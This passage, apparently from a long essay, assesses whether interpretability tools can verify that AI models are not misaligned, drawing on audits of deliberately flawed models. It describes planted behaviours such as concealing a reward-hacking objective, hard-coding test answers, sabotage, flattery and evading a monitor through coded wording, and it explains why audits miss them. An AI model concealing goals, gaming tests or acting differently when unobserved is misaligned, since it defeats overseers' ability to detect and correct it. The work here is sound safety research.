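Researchers test how much the missing part matters by replacing the original activations with the rebuilt ones, letting the model carry on from there, and measuring how much worse it performs, because the size of the error alone doesn't show this. Sharkey and colleagues report figures from 2024, which describe an earlier generation of tools. When researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's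 computing power. In GPT-2 small, a much smaller and older model, performance fell by 10 per cent with dictionaries trained on data for one task and by 40 per cent with dictionaries trained on the full range of text.

Prediction improves slowly with computing power, and a model trained with a tenth as much as GPT-4 can still write fluently, so the GPT-4 result doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the model's abilities disappeared. But the abilities that only the larger model has are often the reason for auditing it. If the reconstruction loses those, researchers are studying a less dangerous model than the one they plan to release.

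A larger dictionary reduces the error but takes considerably more compute, and it doesn't necessarily improve the explanation. In the limit, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, the dictionary would have one entry for every input in its training data, so it would reconstruct those activations perfectly without explaining anything.

### Tracing circuits

Anthropic uses circuit tracing to try to show how a model uses its features, one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explains that researchers first build a "replacement model", in which features replace the components that process each word separately. They then draw a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, remove the minor connections and group related features by hand.

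Two parts of the computation stay unexplained. The replacement model never quite matches the original, so researchers make up the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and treats them as fixed. A graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence and how the model used it, but not why it was moved there.

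In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Even for those, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is a loose figure, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying themselves. It is still useful, because they had every reason to want the method to work. Their best-known example is also more complicated than the summary in Amodei's essay. The model reasoned in two steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but they also found direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

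When interpretability methods capture only part of a model's computation, finding nothing is hard to interpret. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems examined. In the others, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned ahead or had planned using features that their method hadn't captured. Similarly, an auditor who searches for a plan to deceive and finds none can't tell whether the plan is absent or the method missed it.

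Lindsey and colleagues think there is a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss important safety-relevant computation, and that finding no problem would justify only a very modest change in one's view of the model. Under the formula from the previous section, if an audit missed 75 per cent of misaligned models and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of aligned ones, a clean result would reduce a 10 per cent chance of misalignment to about 8 per cent. The 75 per cent is only an illustration, based on the three prompts in four that the method failed to explain. The share of misaligned models missed could be lower, because an auditor can try many prompts and needs only one of them to reveal the flaw.

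### The long tail

Nanda suspects that what remains unexplained in models will be harder to explain than what researchers have explained so far. In his view, models have some clean, interpretable structure and also a massive long tail of odd heuristics, special-case handlers and half-learned behaviours. If he is right, early gains in these figures are a poor guide to later ones, because researchers are explaining the cleanest parts first.

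Lindsey and colleagues found several different mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt, and they call the complexity behind even simple answers their most consistent finding. Many of the features involved are uninteresting, though. On an addition problem, for example, a large share represent only that the text is about numbers, or push the model towards answering with some number. An auditor can safely skip most of these, so a complicated attribution graph isn't always a cause for concern.

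The model organism trained to exploit reward models is a more troubling case. One bias it had learned to exploit was a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, suitable or not. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The features for reward-model biases, which are the obvious explanation, contributed only weakly to this answer. Most of the influence came from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, that favoured chocolate directly. Training seems to have given the model a habit of suggesting chocolate as well as the goal of exploiting reward models.

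Chocolate soup is harmless, but a model could learn to overstate its test results in the same way. An auditor who looked at the cooking features would have seen nothing suspicious, because their labels were about cooking. The reward-model features were the readable part of the flaw and only a minor contributor to it, but turning them down was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". An auditor who found only those features would have had a real lead but an incomplete account of why the model misbehaved.

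### Whether an explanation can be short and still cover the exceptions

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that better tools won't solve the problem, because a useful explanation has to be short. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while they estimate that an explanation people can grasp is around a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of at least a billion. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a vastly simpler model would have done the same job. Any explanation short enough to grasp must therefore leave out nearly everything, including the edge cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, which they argue are often where the risks are.

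Hendrycks and Hiscott's best example is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. After months of intensive work, researchers identified a group of components that seemed to be responsible for one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components performed worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved too. Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote a psychologist's finding that explaining things encourages learners to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions. The finding concerns human learners, but it is relevant because humans will read the explanations.

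The size comparison proves less than it appears to, because it assumes that one person needs one explanation of the whole model. Nobody can hold a country's entire tax code in mind, but an accountant can look up the rule for a particular case. Researchers could likewise keep millions of small explanations and have AI systems search them. Much of a model's size presumably also comes from storing facts such as the capital of Texas, which an auditor has no reason to summarise.

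What an explanation leaves out also depends on its purpose. Researchers who want to predict the model's typical behaviour will leave out the rare cases. If they want to know when the model treats its overseers differently from other people, they can keep those cases and leave out everything about unrelated subjects such as poetry and geography.

An older essay, *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), goes further than Hendrycks and Hiscott. It compares advanced AI systems to ecosystems and argues that the most efficient way to find out what such a system will do in an environment is to run it there. A reader replied in the comments that nobody can predict the moves of the game-playing program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, the reader suggested, researchers might discover that a model checks whether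 it is being tested and behaves differently depending on the result, even if they can't predict what it will do next. The reader admitted that this was unrealistically optimistic, but couldn't see how the essay ruled it out. The essay accepts that coarse predictions can be reliable, but argues that their scope is probably limited.

This reply works well for finding flaws. It is less convincing for verification, because the claim that a model never knowingly works against its overseers is short but covers every input. An explanation of the model's typical behaviour supports only the weaker claim that it usually doesn't. To show that it never does, researchers also have to examine the atypical cases, which short explanations tend to leave out.

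Sparse autoencoders can lose exceptions in this way. Sharkey and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a feature that seems to mean "begins with e" is inactive on the word "elephant". The autoencoder already has a feature for elephants, and the training penalty on using many features at once favors having that feature also represent the first letter. A researcher who read the label "begins with e" would have no reason to expect the gap. A feature labelled "deceiving the user" could have similar gaps.

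The compression argument also applies to representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. This method works with patterns of activity across many neurons, such as a direction for honesty, without tracing the circuits behind them. A single direction is an even shorter description than a circuit, so it should leave out exceptions too. Hendrycks and Hiscott's case for scaling back mechanistic interpretability therefore has to rest mainly on their criticism of its track record.

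### Whether deception is in the readable part

Low coverage matters less if researchers can read the parts of the model that matter for safety. An auditor looking for sabotage doesn't need to know how the model chooses rhymes. But it is hard to know in advance which parts are relevant and to have features for them. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers need a particular concept for a practical task, the dictionary more often than not has no small set of features that captures it.

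Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the clean part of the model, though he says he can't be sure. The best evidence for this guess is an Anthropic paper from July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would, on average, affect the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. For each layer they compute

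J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the list of activations at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The average is taken over many positions in 1,000 prompts. It keeps a concept's general tendency to make the model use a word and removes whatever one particular prompt happened to do with it. This gives a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary, and researchers can then list the words whose directions are most active at any point.

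Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time. The part of the activations they account for, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, never makes up more than 10 per cent of the variance. Much of the model's multi-step reasoning depends on the J-space, even though it explains the model very poorly when judged by reconstruction error.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

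This doesn't show that the J-space is special, since the same concept might be just as effective elsewhere in the activations. So the researchers built a representation of the hidden step without using the lens and split it in two. The part inside the J-space held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28 per cent, and on 6 per cent when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

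Suppressing the most active J-space directions altogether changed the model's predictions on ordinary text relatively little, but in the strongest version of the test, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. This suggests that a small and fairly readable part of the model does much of the computation auditors care about, which is good news for them. But it also makes average performance a risky measure of coverage, because a reconstruction could score well on ordinary text and still lack the ability an auditor most needs to study.

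To plan a deception, a model presumably has to work out what its overseers know, what they would do if they knew more, and what to tell them instead. If it doesn't write those steps down, they should pass through something like the J-space. In line with this, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code.

Other experiments show what the J-space leaves out. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the model tracked line lengths well enough to break its lines in the right place, but numbers appeared in the lens only when a question required them. Anthropic says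 in its summary that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does.

The paper therefore supports Nanda's guess for deception that the model has to think through. It is much less reassuring about a harmful tendency so well practised that the model can act on it without reasoning, as with the habit of recommending chocolate. In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an approximate and incomplete picture of the underlying structure.

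### Running only the explained part

A reader suggested to Nanda that researchers could run only the explained 99.9 per cent of a model. The reader hoped that this part would be capable enough to automate research. Failing that, it could serve as a trusted overseer while researchers worked to explain the rest.

Researchers already test this idea on a small scale whenever they replace a model's activations with reconstructed ones, and the results so far aren't encouraging. Substituting a single dictionary's reconstructions into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Circuit tracing's replacement model matches the original only when it includes error nodes and attention patterns copied from the original, so it can't run on the explained part alone. Another participant in the discussion with Nanda thought that no explanation had yet accounted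 for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain.

It also isn't obvious what 99.9 per cent would refer to. If it means performance on ordinary text, it barely reflects rare behaviour. If a model sabotages one task in 10,000, the reconstruction could keep or lose that tendency and score almost the same.

Nanda worried that a reconstruction might carry over more than researchers realise. For example, suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 0.731 on one input and 0.738 on another. A researcher would read both as "Texas is relevant", but later layers receive the exact numbers and could respond to the difference. The reconstruction would then preserve a signal that is not described by any label. Nanda put the chance that a superintelligent model could deliberately smuggle something unwanted into such a system at more than 0.1 per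 cent. That alone would exceed the error that the developer in the previous section was willing to accept.

The overseer version requires less, because an overseer can be useful without being as capable as the model it watches. A system that performed like a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training might be good enough. But the altered GPT-4 wouldn't qualify, because the researchers had inserted only one dictionary and left the rest of the model unchanged and unexplained.

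## How anyone would know that a finding is correct

Researchers may find a feature but label it wrongly. Suppose an auditor sees that a feature labelled "deceiving the user" is active while a model writes a progress report for its developers. The label may be accurate, or the feature may respond to progress reports or to any text that mentions deception. To tell which, the auditor needs ground truth, meaning a correct answer established independently of the tool being tested. Interpretability researchers usually lack a check like the biopsy doctors can use to test whether a scan has correctly identified a tumour.

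Nobody designed a model's computation, so researchers have no record of what its numbers represent to check a finding against. For simple concepts, they can get close to ground truth from the text, for example by testing a probe for Texas on passages that are clearly about Texas. To test a probe for secret plans in the same way, they would need passages in which a model certainly had a secret plan and others in which it certainly didn't.

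Researchers have several times found that sensible-looking explanations were wrong, or had little to do with what the network had learned. Without ground truth to check against, people are tempted to trust an explanation because it makes sense.

### Explanations that looked right

An early case involved saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's decision. If the map for a picture of a bird picks out the bird's outline, the network seems to have recognised the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. Some kinds of map changed, as they should, but others, which mostly traced the edges in the picture, barely changed even though the network could no longer recognise anything.

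In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar problem with text. BERT was an early Google language model, and researchers often interpreted its neurons by reading the sentences that activated them most. The same neuron could appear to stand for one clear concept when the sentences came from one collection of text, and for a different concept when they came from another. Researchers still label features by the texts that activate them most, so a label can still depend on which texts they search.

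Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied Adebayo's check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, using the normal version of each model and versions with random weights. As a control, they also replaced each incoming word with fresh random noise, so that no feature could respond consistently to anything.

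They then scored the features with a standard automated test. One language model reads examples of text on which a feature is active and writes an explanation. A language model is then given further examples with certain words marked, and uses the explanation to judge whether the feature is active on those words. In the largest model they tested, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained one, while the control scored near chance. Measures of reconstruction quality were often similar too. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

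A network with random weights can have interpretable features because the same word still enters it as the same numbers every time. A feature can therefore be active whenever the text contains "Tuesday", and the label "the word Tuesday" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few words. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they represent more abstract concepts.

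So the autoencoders weren't necessarily wrong about the random networks, but the result is a problem for anyone who cites a high average score as evidence that a tool has found what a model learned. Some steering experiments can distinguish a trained network from a random one where the scores can't. For example, a random network can't name the capital of Texas or switch its answer to "Sacramento" when researchers swap Texas for California.

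### When several explanations fit

A different weakness of steering and similar interventions is that more than one explanation may pass these tests. For example, a network that reports whether exactly one of two switches is on might check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. It might instead check for "first on, second off" and "first off, second on", and answer yes if either holds. The two methods give the same answer in all four cases, so researchers would hope to tell them apart by looking inside the network for the intermediate steps.

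*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that examining a network's internals may not settle which explanation of its behaviour is correct. Its experiments tested explanations of small trained networks against the field's strict causal criteria. Even with only two candidate algorithms, the experiments found perfect implementations of both in the same network, each in several places. They also found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and more than one valid interpretation of any given circuit. In statistical terms, the explanation isn't identifiable, because the criteria for a valid explanation don't single one out.

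Sometimes it doesn't matter which explanation is correct. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends partly on its intended use, and that a crude intervention needs less detail than a guarantee about performance. If two explanations predict the same behaviour on every possible input, a developer concerned only with the model's behaviour can use either.

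The danger is that two explanations can fit every input researchers have tried but predict different behavior on others. For example, a model may refuse to help with a cyberattack because the attack would do harm, or because it expects its developers to read the conversation. If researchers think of both explanations, they can look for an input that distinguishes them, such as a convincing sign that nobody is reading. They won't look for one if they stop at the first explanation that passes their tests. Researchers can't tell from the small networks how often competing explanations pass the same tests in large models, where they can test an explanation on far more varied inputs but also have far more places to find a spurious match.

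### Putting activations into words

Researchers have recently tried to skip labelling features and have a model describe activations in plain English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations at one point in a text and writes a few short passages about them. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activations from those passages alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. In the Claude versions, the rebuilt activations eventually captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the originals.

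Nothing in this training rewards the verbaliser for writing true sentences, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this less likely by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They also paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

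But the verbaliser also produces false claims. It wrongly described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to a particular chronicle. Claims were more often correct when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring words rather than appearing once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming anything important by another method.

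Anthropic also released versions of the tool for four open models, and Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the descriptions these versions produced. They used a separate language model to split each description into claims and compare them with the text that the studied model had been reading. The text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims, depending on the model. In an example from one of the tools they examined, the text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

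The descriptions were still informative, since a language model that saw only a description could pick out the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. A wrong name may help the reconstructor if it conveys that the text is about an unusual personal name, so training can reward made-up names. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in the Claude versions.

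The figure of 76 to 93 per cent needs careful interpretation because it comes from comparing claims with the text, not with the model's internal state. If a model suspected a test without saying so, and the verbaliser correctly reported this, the claim would still count as unsupported unless the text mentioned a test. Auditors are most interested in claims of this kind, and nobody knows what share of them is true. Still, the verbaliser can't reliably report a name that appears in the text, which is a good reason not to trust its claims about a model's unstated suspicions.

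Several groups have tried to reduce the number of invented claims. Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task so that it rewards more of the information in a description, which slowed the growth of unsupported claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded claims that a language model could verify and penalised those it could refute. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims much more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. It remains unclear whether this method also improves claims that nobody can check.

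*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rebuilds the source text from a model's activations, then has a separate model answer questions about the rebuilt text. The system beat the strongest alternative by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist of the text and by up to 9.3 points at recovering the details. People can also read the rebuilt text themselves. However, auditors normally have the original text already, so a more accurate reconstruction isn't much use to them.

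Researchers who use a verbaliser, a model that describes another model's activations in words, need what *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) calls privileged information, which comes from the activations themselves. It is easy to confuse this with what the verbaliser learned in its own training. If a verbaliser can tell that a passage is about Dallas, it may mention Texas because its training linked the two, whether or not the studied model's activations represented Texas. Lek and colleagues cite evidence that this sometimes happens.

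Bazzani and Mossing built tests with known answers. In one, the open model Qwen3-8B had to identify the native language of an essay's writer or the period when a book was written. It usually did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text, which suggests that the tool can bring out knowledge that the model has but doesn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with either.

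In another of their tests, the researchers showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, and then one with the square beside a wrong option. If the model chose a wrong answer, they removed the square and asked again. A changed answer showed that the square had misled it. A judge then tried to work out from a description of the activations whether this had happened. Scores stopped rising early in training, and none of the improvements to the tool helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, that is a serious limitation for an auditor who wants to know whether a model would still have behaved well if it had not been watched.

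Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no correct answers about evaluation awareness to check the tool against, so they changed things that should affect that awareness. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For all eleven, the tool then reported awareness as often as before or less often. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested also moved the reports in the expected direction. This is reasonable evidence that the tool tracks something real, but the researchers don't claim that it gives the right rate of awareness. In one evaluation it reported awareness less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 points from responses thousands of words long.

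### The hidden-objective audit

The most direct way to get ground truth is to plant a flaw in a model and have people who don't know what it is try to find it. Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind, which Amodei cites, and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, March 2025). The model organism was the variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that recommended chocolate soup.

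The model's planted flaw was a general aim to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when this was bad for the user. To give it this aim, the researchers first trained it on invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper. The paper supposedly listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. They held back the other five to check whether it had learned the general aim or only a list of habits. The model exploited those five as well. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, called the work a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project" in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

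Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. VentureBeat reported that three of them had its weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. Only the three teams with fuller access found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and behavioural tricks, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own. A model trained to conceal something when it answers as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as someone else.

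This result shows that people can uncover a concealed objective in a language model. It is much weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the teams that had the weights also had the training data. Anyone who searched that data for "reward model" had a good chance of finding the Oxford documents. The result also comes from a single model, so it gives almost no information about how often auditors would miss a concealed objective.

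### Automated auditors play the same game

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could play it repeatedly from the same starting point. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

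Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, recounting the same experiments, note that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model organism's own training data, which included the Oxford documents. They failed with one trained on text without those documents. So the autoencoder may have worked as a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. If a flaw arose by accident, there might be no such documents to find.

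The same researchers ran the game again in 2026 with natural language autoencoders. This time they trained the interpretability tools only on generic text. Agents with the new tool could identify the objective without access to the training data, which researchers had not reliably managed before. A typical agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found a reference to known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they showed individual biases, such as the chocolate one, but not the idea that connected them.

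This is the strongest result so far for internal tools in the hidden-objective game, though the researchers had an advantage that a real auditor wouldn't have. They applied the tool just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When a version of the tool was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have to try several layers and decide which descriptions to believe. The tool also didn't significantly increase how many individual quirks the agents found. When agents could search only the first-stage training data, which contained the Oxford documents, searching worked well by itself and adding the tool didn't help.

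In another test of automated auditors, Anthropic planted three saboteur models and put them through its pre-deployment audit. The automated agent found only one of them. A person caught the other two by reading what the models had written in some of the transcripts that the agent had rated most concerning.

### A larger set of flawed models

One model with one flaw is too narrow a basis for comparing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 flawed models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and hard-coding the expected answers to programming tests. The researchers instilled each behaviour by training on either conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They combined each approach with two methods of training the model not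 to confess, one more effective than the other.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. They ran each configuration 16 times on every target model.

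With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised the success rate to 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. Each used a second model to write many varied prompts, which made the target continue raw text, write the user's side of a conversation, or finish a reply that someone else had begun.

White-box tools helped most on the easiest targets, which were the models trained on documents with the weaker protection against confessing. Five white-box tools raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same protection, and they lowered success by between three and four percentage points on all the models with the stronger protection. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the target to be honest made results worse,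 partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and so misled the agent.

Some useful cases don't show in the averages. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. But with two of the black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. In another case, closer to what developers fear, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour. On two versions of the model, making it write the user's side of the conversation exposed the behaviour in nearly every run, because the imagined users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic.

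Supporters of interpretability can fairly reply that the agent used the tools badly. When the target hard-coded its answers to programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the flaw. A more capable auditor might have followed up the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this gap to narrow as agents improve, though better agents would presumably also get more out of black-box tools. They also cite a separate game with models that deliberately underperformed, where black-box access wasn't enough. Their results are evidence against the claim that only internal tools can find hidden behaviour, but they leave open whether internal tools will be necessary for models that hide it better.

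Even the best configuration failed in 42 per cent of runs. If an audit of real models had that miss rate and the 5 per cent false-alarm rate from the earlier examples, a clean result would reduce a 10 per cent chance of misalignment to 4.7 per cent. This estimate is optimistic, because the agent knew that there was something to find and had ten guesses.

Researchers also can't use AuditBench to measure the false alarm rate, because every target model has a planted flaw. They would need models they already knew to be aligned, which is what verification is supposed to establish. An unmodified copy of Llama isn't a safe substitute because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove its existing quirks, so an agent that reports a problem they didn't plant may be right.

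### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

A flaw that researchers plant in a few hours of training may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which Julian Minder and colleagues compared activations before and after this kind of narrow training. The training had changed a small, readable part of the model, and an agent could often tell from the difference in activations what the training had been about. A flaw that developed gradually, across many kinds of training, might be spread more thinly. The auditor would also have no earlier version without the flaw to use for comparison.

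Deception raises a harder problem, because researchers may not be able to tell whether they have planted it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. The paper compares this with simpler deception in animals, such as a stick insect whose shape fools predators or an opossum that plays dead by instinct. A poker player's bluff is strategic, because the player chooses it for what it will make an opponent believe. Developers mainly need to detect this strategic kind.

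Many supposed examples of AI deception may be reflexes, like an opossum playing dead. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The name probably triggers the wrong answers regardless of what Alice believes. A detector that flagged this model every time might have learned to recognise only a reflex, and could then miss a model that reasoned about how to mislead its overseers.

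Smith and colleagues give a less obvious example from an earlier experiment, in which researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it if its summaries mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this or merely acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. The transcripts look the same either way, so nobody can be sure whether a good deception detector should flag them.

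Other researchers induce deception by putting a model in a fictional scenario that encourages it. Smith and colleagues doubt that this gives clear examples, because the model may treat the scenario as an instruction to play a character. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it said elsewhere may be sincerely reporting a new belief. In each case, researchers would have to know the model's beliefs or goals, which the detector is meant to reveal, before they could label the example.

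Smith and colleagues discuss several ways around the problem and think each would help but none is enough. Researchers could test for lying, meaning any statement the model believes to be false, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could take their labels from the chain of thought, an approach Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones. They could use fine-tuned model organisms, but these raise the same questions about motive as ordinary models. They could also hope that a detector trained on simple deception will work on complex deception, as has happened with other skills in machine learning, but to confirm that it does, they would need some trustworthy examples of complex deception.

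Planted flaws can still provide useful evidence. If they are easier to find than natural ones, success at finding them means less, but an audit that misses them has failed an easy test. AuditBench's low scores are informative for that reason. Planted flaws needn't be simple reflexes. In Anthropic's open replication of the hidden-objective model, further tests suggested that the model had adopted the general aim. Researchers can also learn a good deal about a model's motive by changing its situation. If it misleads its overseers only when it has reason to think they will believe it, a reflex becomes a less likely explanation.

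Nobody knows which training method produces the best imitation of a future misaligned model, so Sheshadri and colleagues vary how they plant the flaws and recommend testing audits on many kinds of model. Their results show that a developer who tested only the easiest type would have been far too optimistic. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on that type and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although the planted behaviours were the same.

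Smith and colleagues add that many of their criticisms also apply to black-box methods, such as asking a model whether it has just lied. These shared criticisms are therefore no reason to prefer behavioural testing to interpretability. But anyone who proposes interpretability as the more reliable check needs evidence that it is, and good examples of deception are scarce whichever method is being tested.

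### How many flawed models an audit must catch

Suppose that researchers solved this problem and could produce as many realistic flawed models as they liked. They could then estimate the miss rate by counting. If an audit misses a share m of flawed models, and the results are independent, the chance that it catches all of n models is

(1 − m)ⁿ

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, researchers need a result that would occur no more than 5 per cent of the time if the rate were 1 per cent or higher. They therefore need 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which gives

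n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The audit must catch 299 different flawed models without missing any. If it misses one or two, the researchers need a larger sample to support the same claim.

| Miss rate to rule out | Models needed if the audit misses none | If it misses one | If it misses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The developer who started with a 10 per cent chance of misalignment and wanted to reach 0.1 per cent needed a miss rate below about 0.9 per cent. To show that, the developer would have to test 332 models without a miss. Anthropic's audit caught all three of the sabotage models planted to test it. By the same calculation, that result rules out only miss rates above 63 per cent. The 2024 safety-case sketch also called for three model organisms, so most of its evidence about missed flaws would have to come from the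 red team.

A perfect score on all 56 AuditBench models would rule out miss rates above about 5 per cent, if the results were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because the models share 14 behaviours. If an audit that caught one version of a behaviour always caught the other three, the effective sample would be 14, and a perfect score would rule out only miss rates above 19 per cent. Running the audit 16 times on each model gives a better estimate of how often it catches those particular flaws, but adds no new flaws to the sample.

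Making 299 flawed models looks feasible, since Sheshadri and colleagues automated much of the work of making their 56. Making 299 that differ in the ways that matter would be much harder, and the calculation is valid only if they are a random sample of the flaws that training might produce. Suppose that an audit misses 1 per cent of flaws like the planted ones and half of all others. If one in ten real flaws is unlike the planted ones, the true miss rate is 5.9 per cent, and testing the audit on thousands more flaws like the planted ones wouldn't reveal it.

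## What internal analysis has added to the assessment of released models

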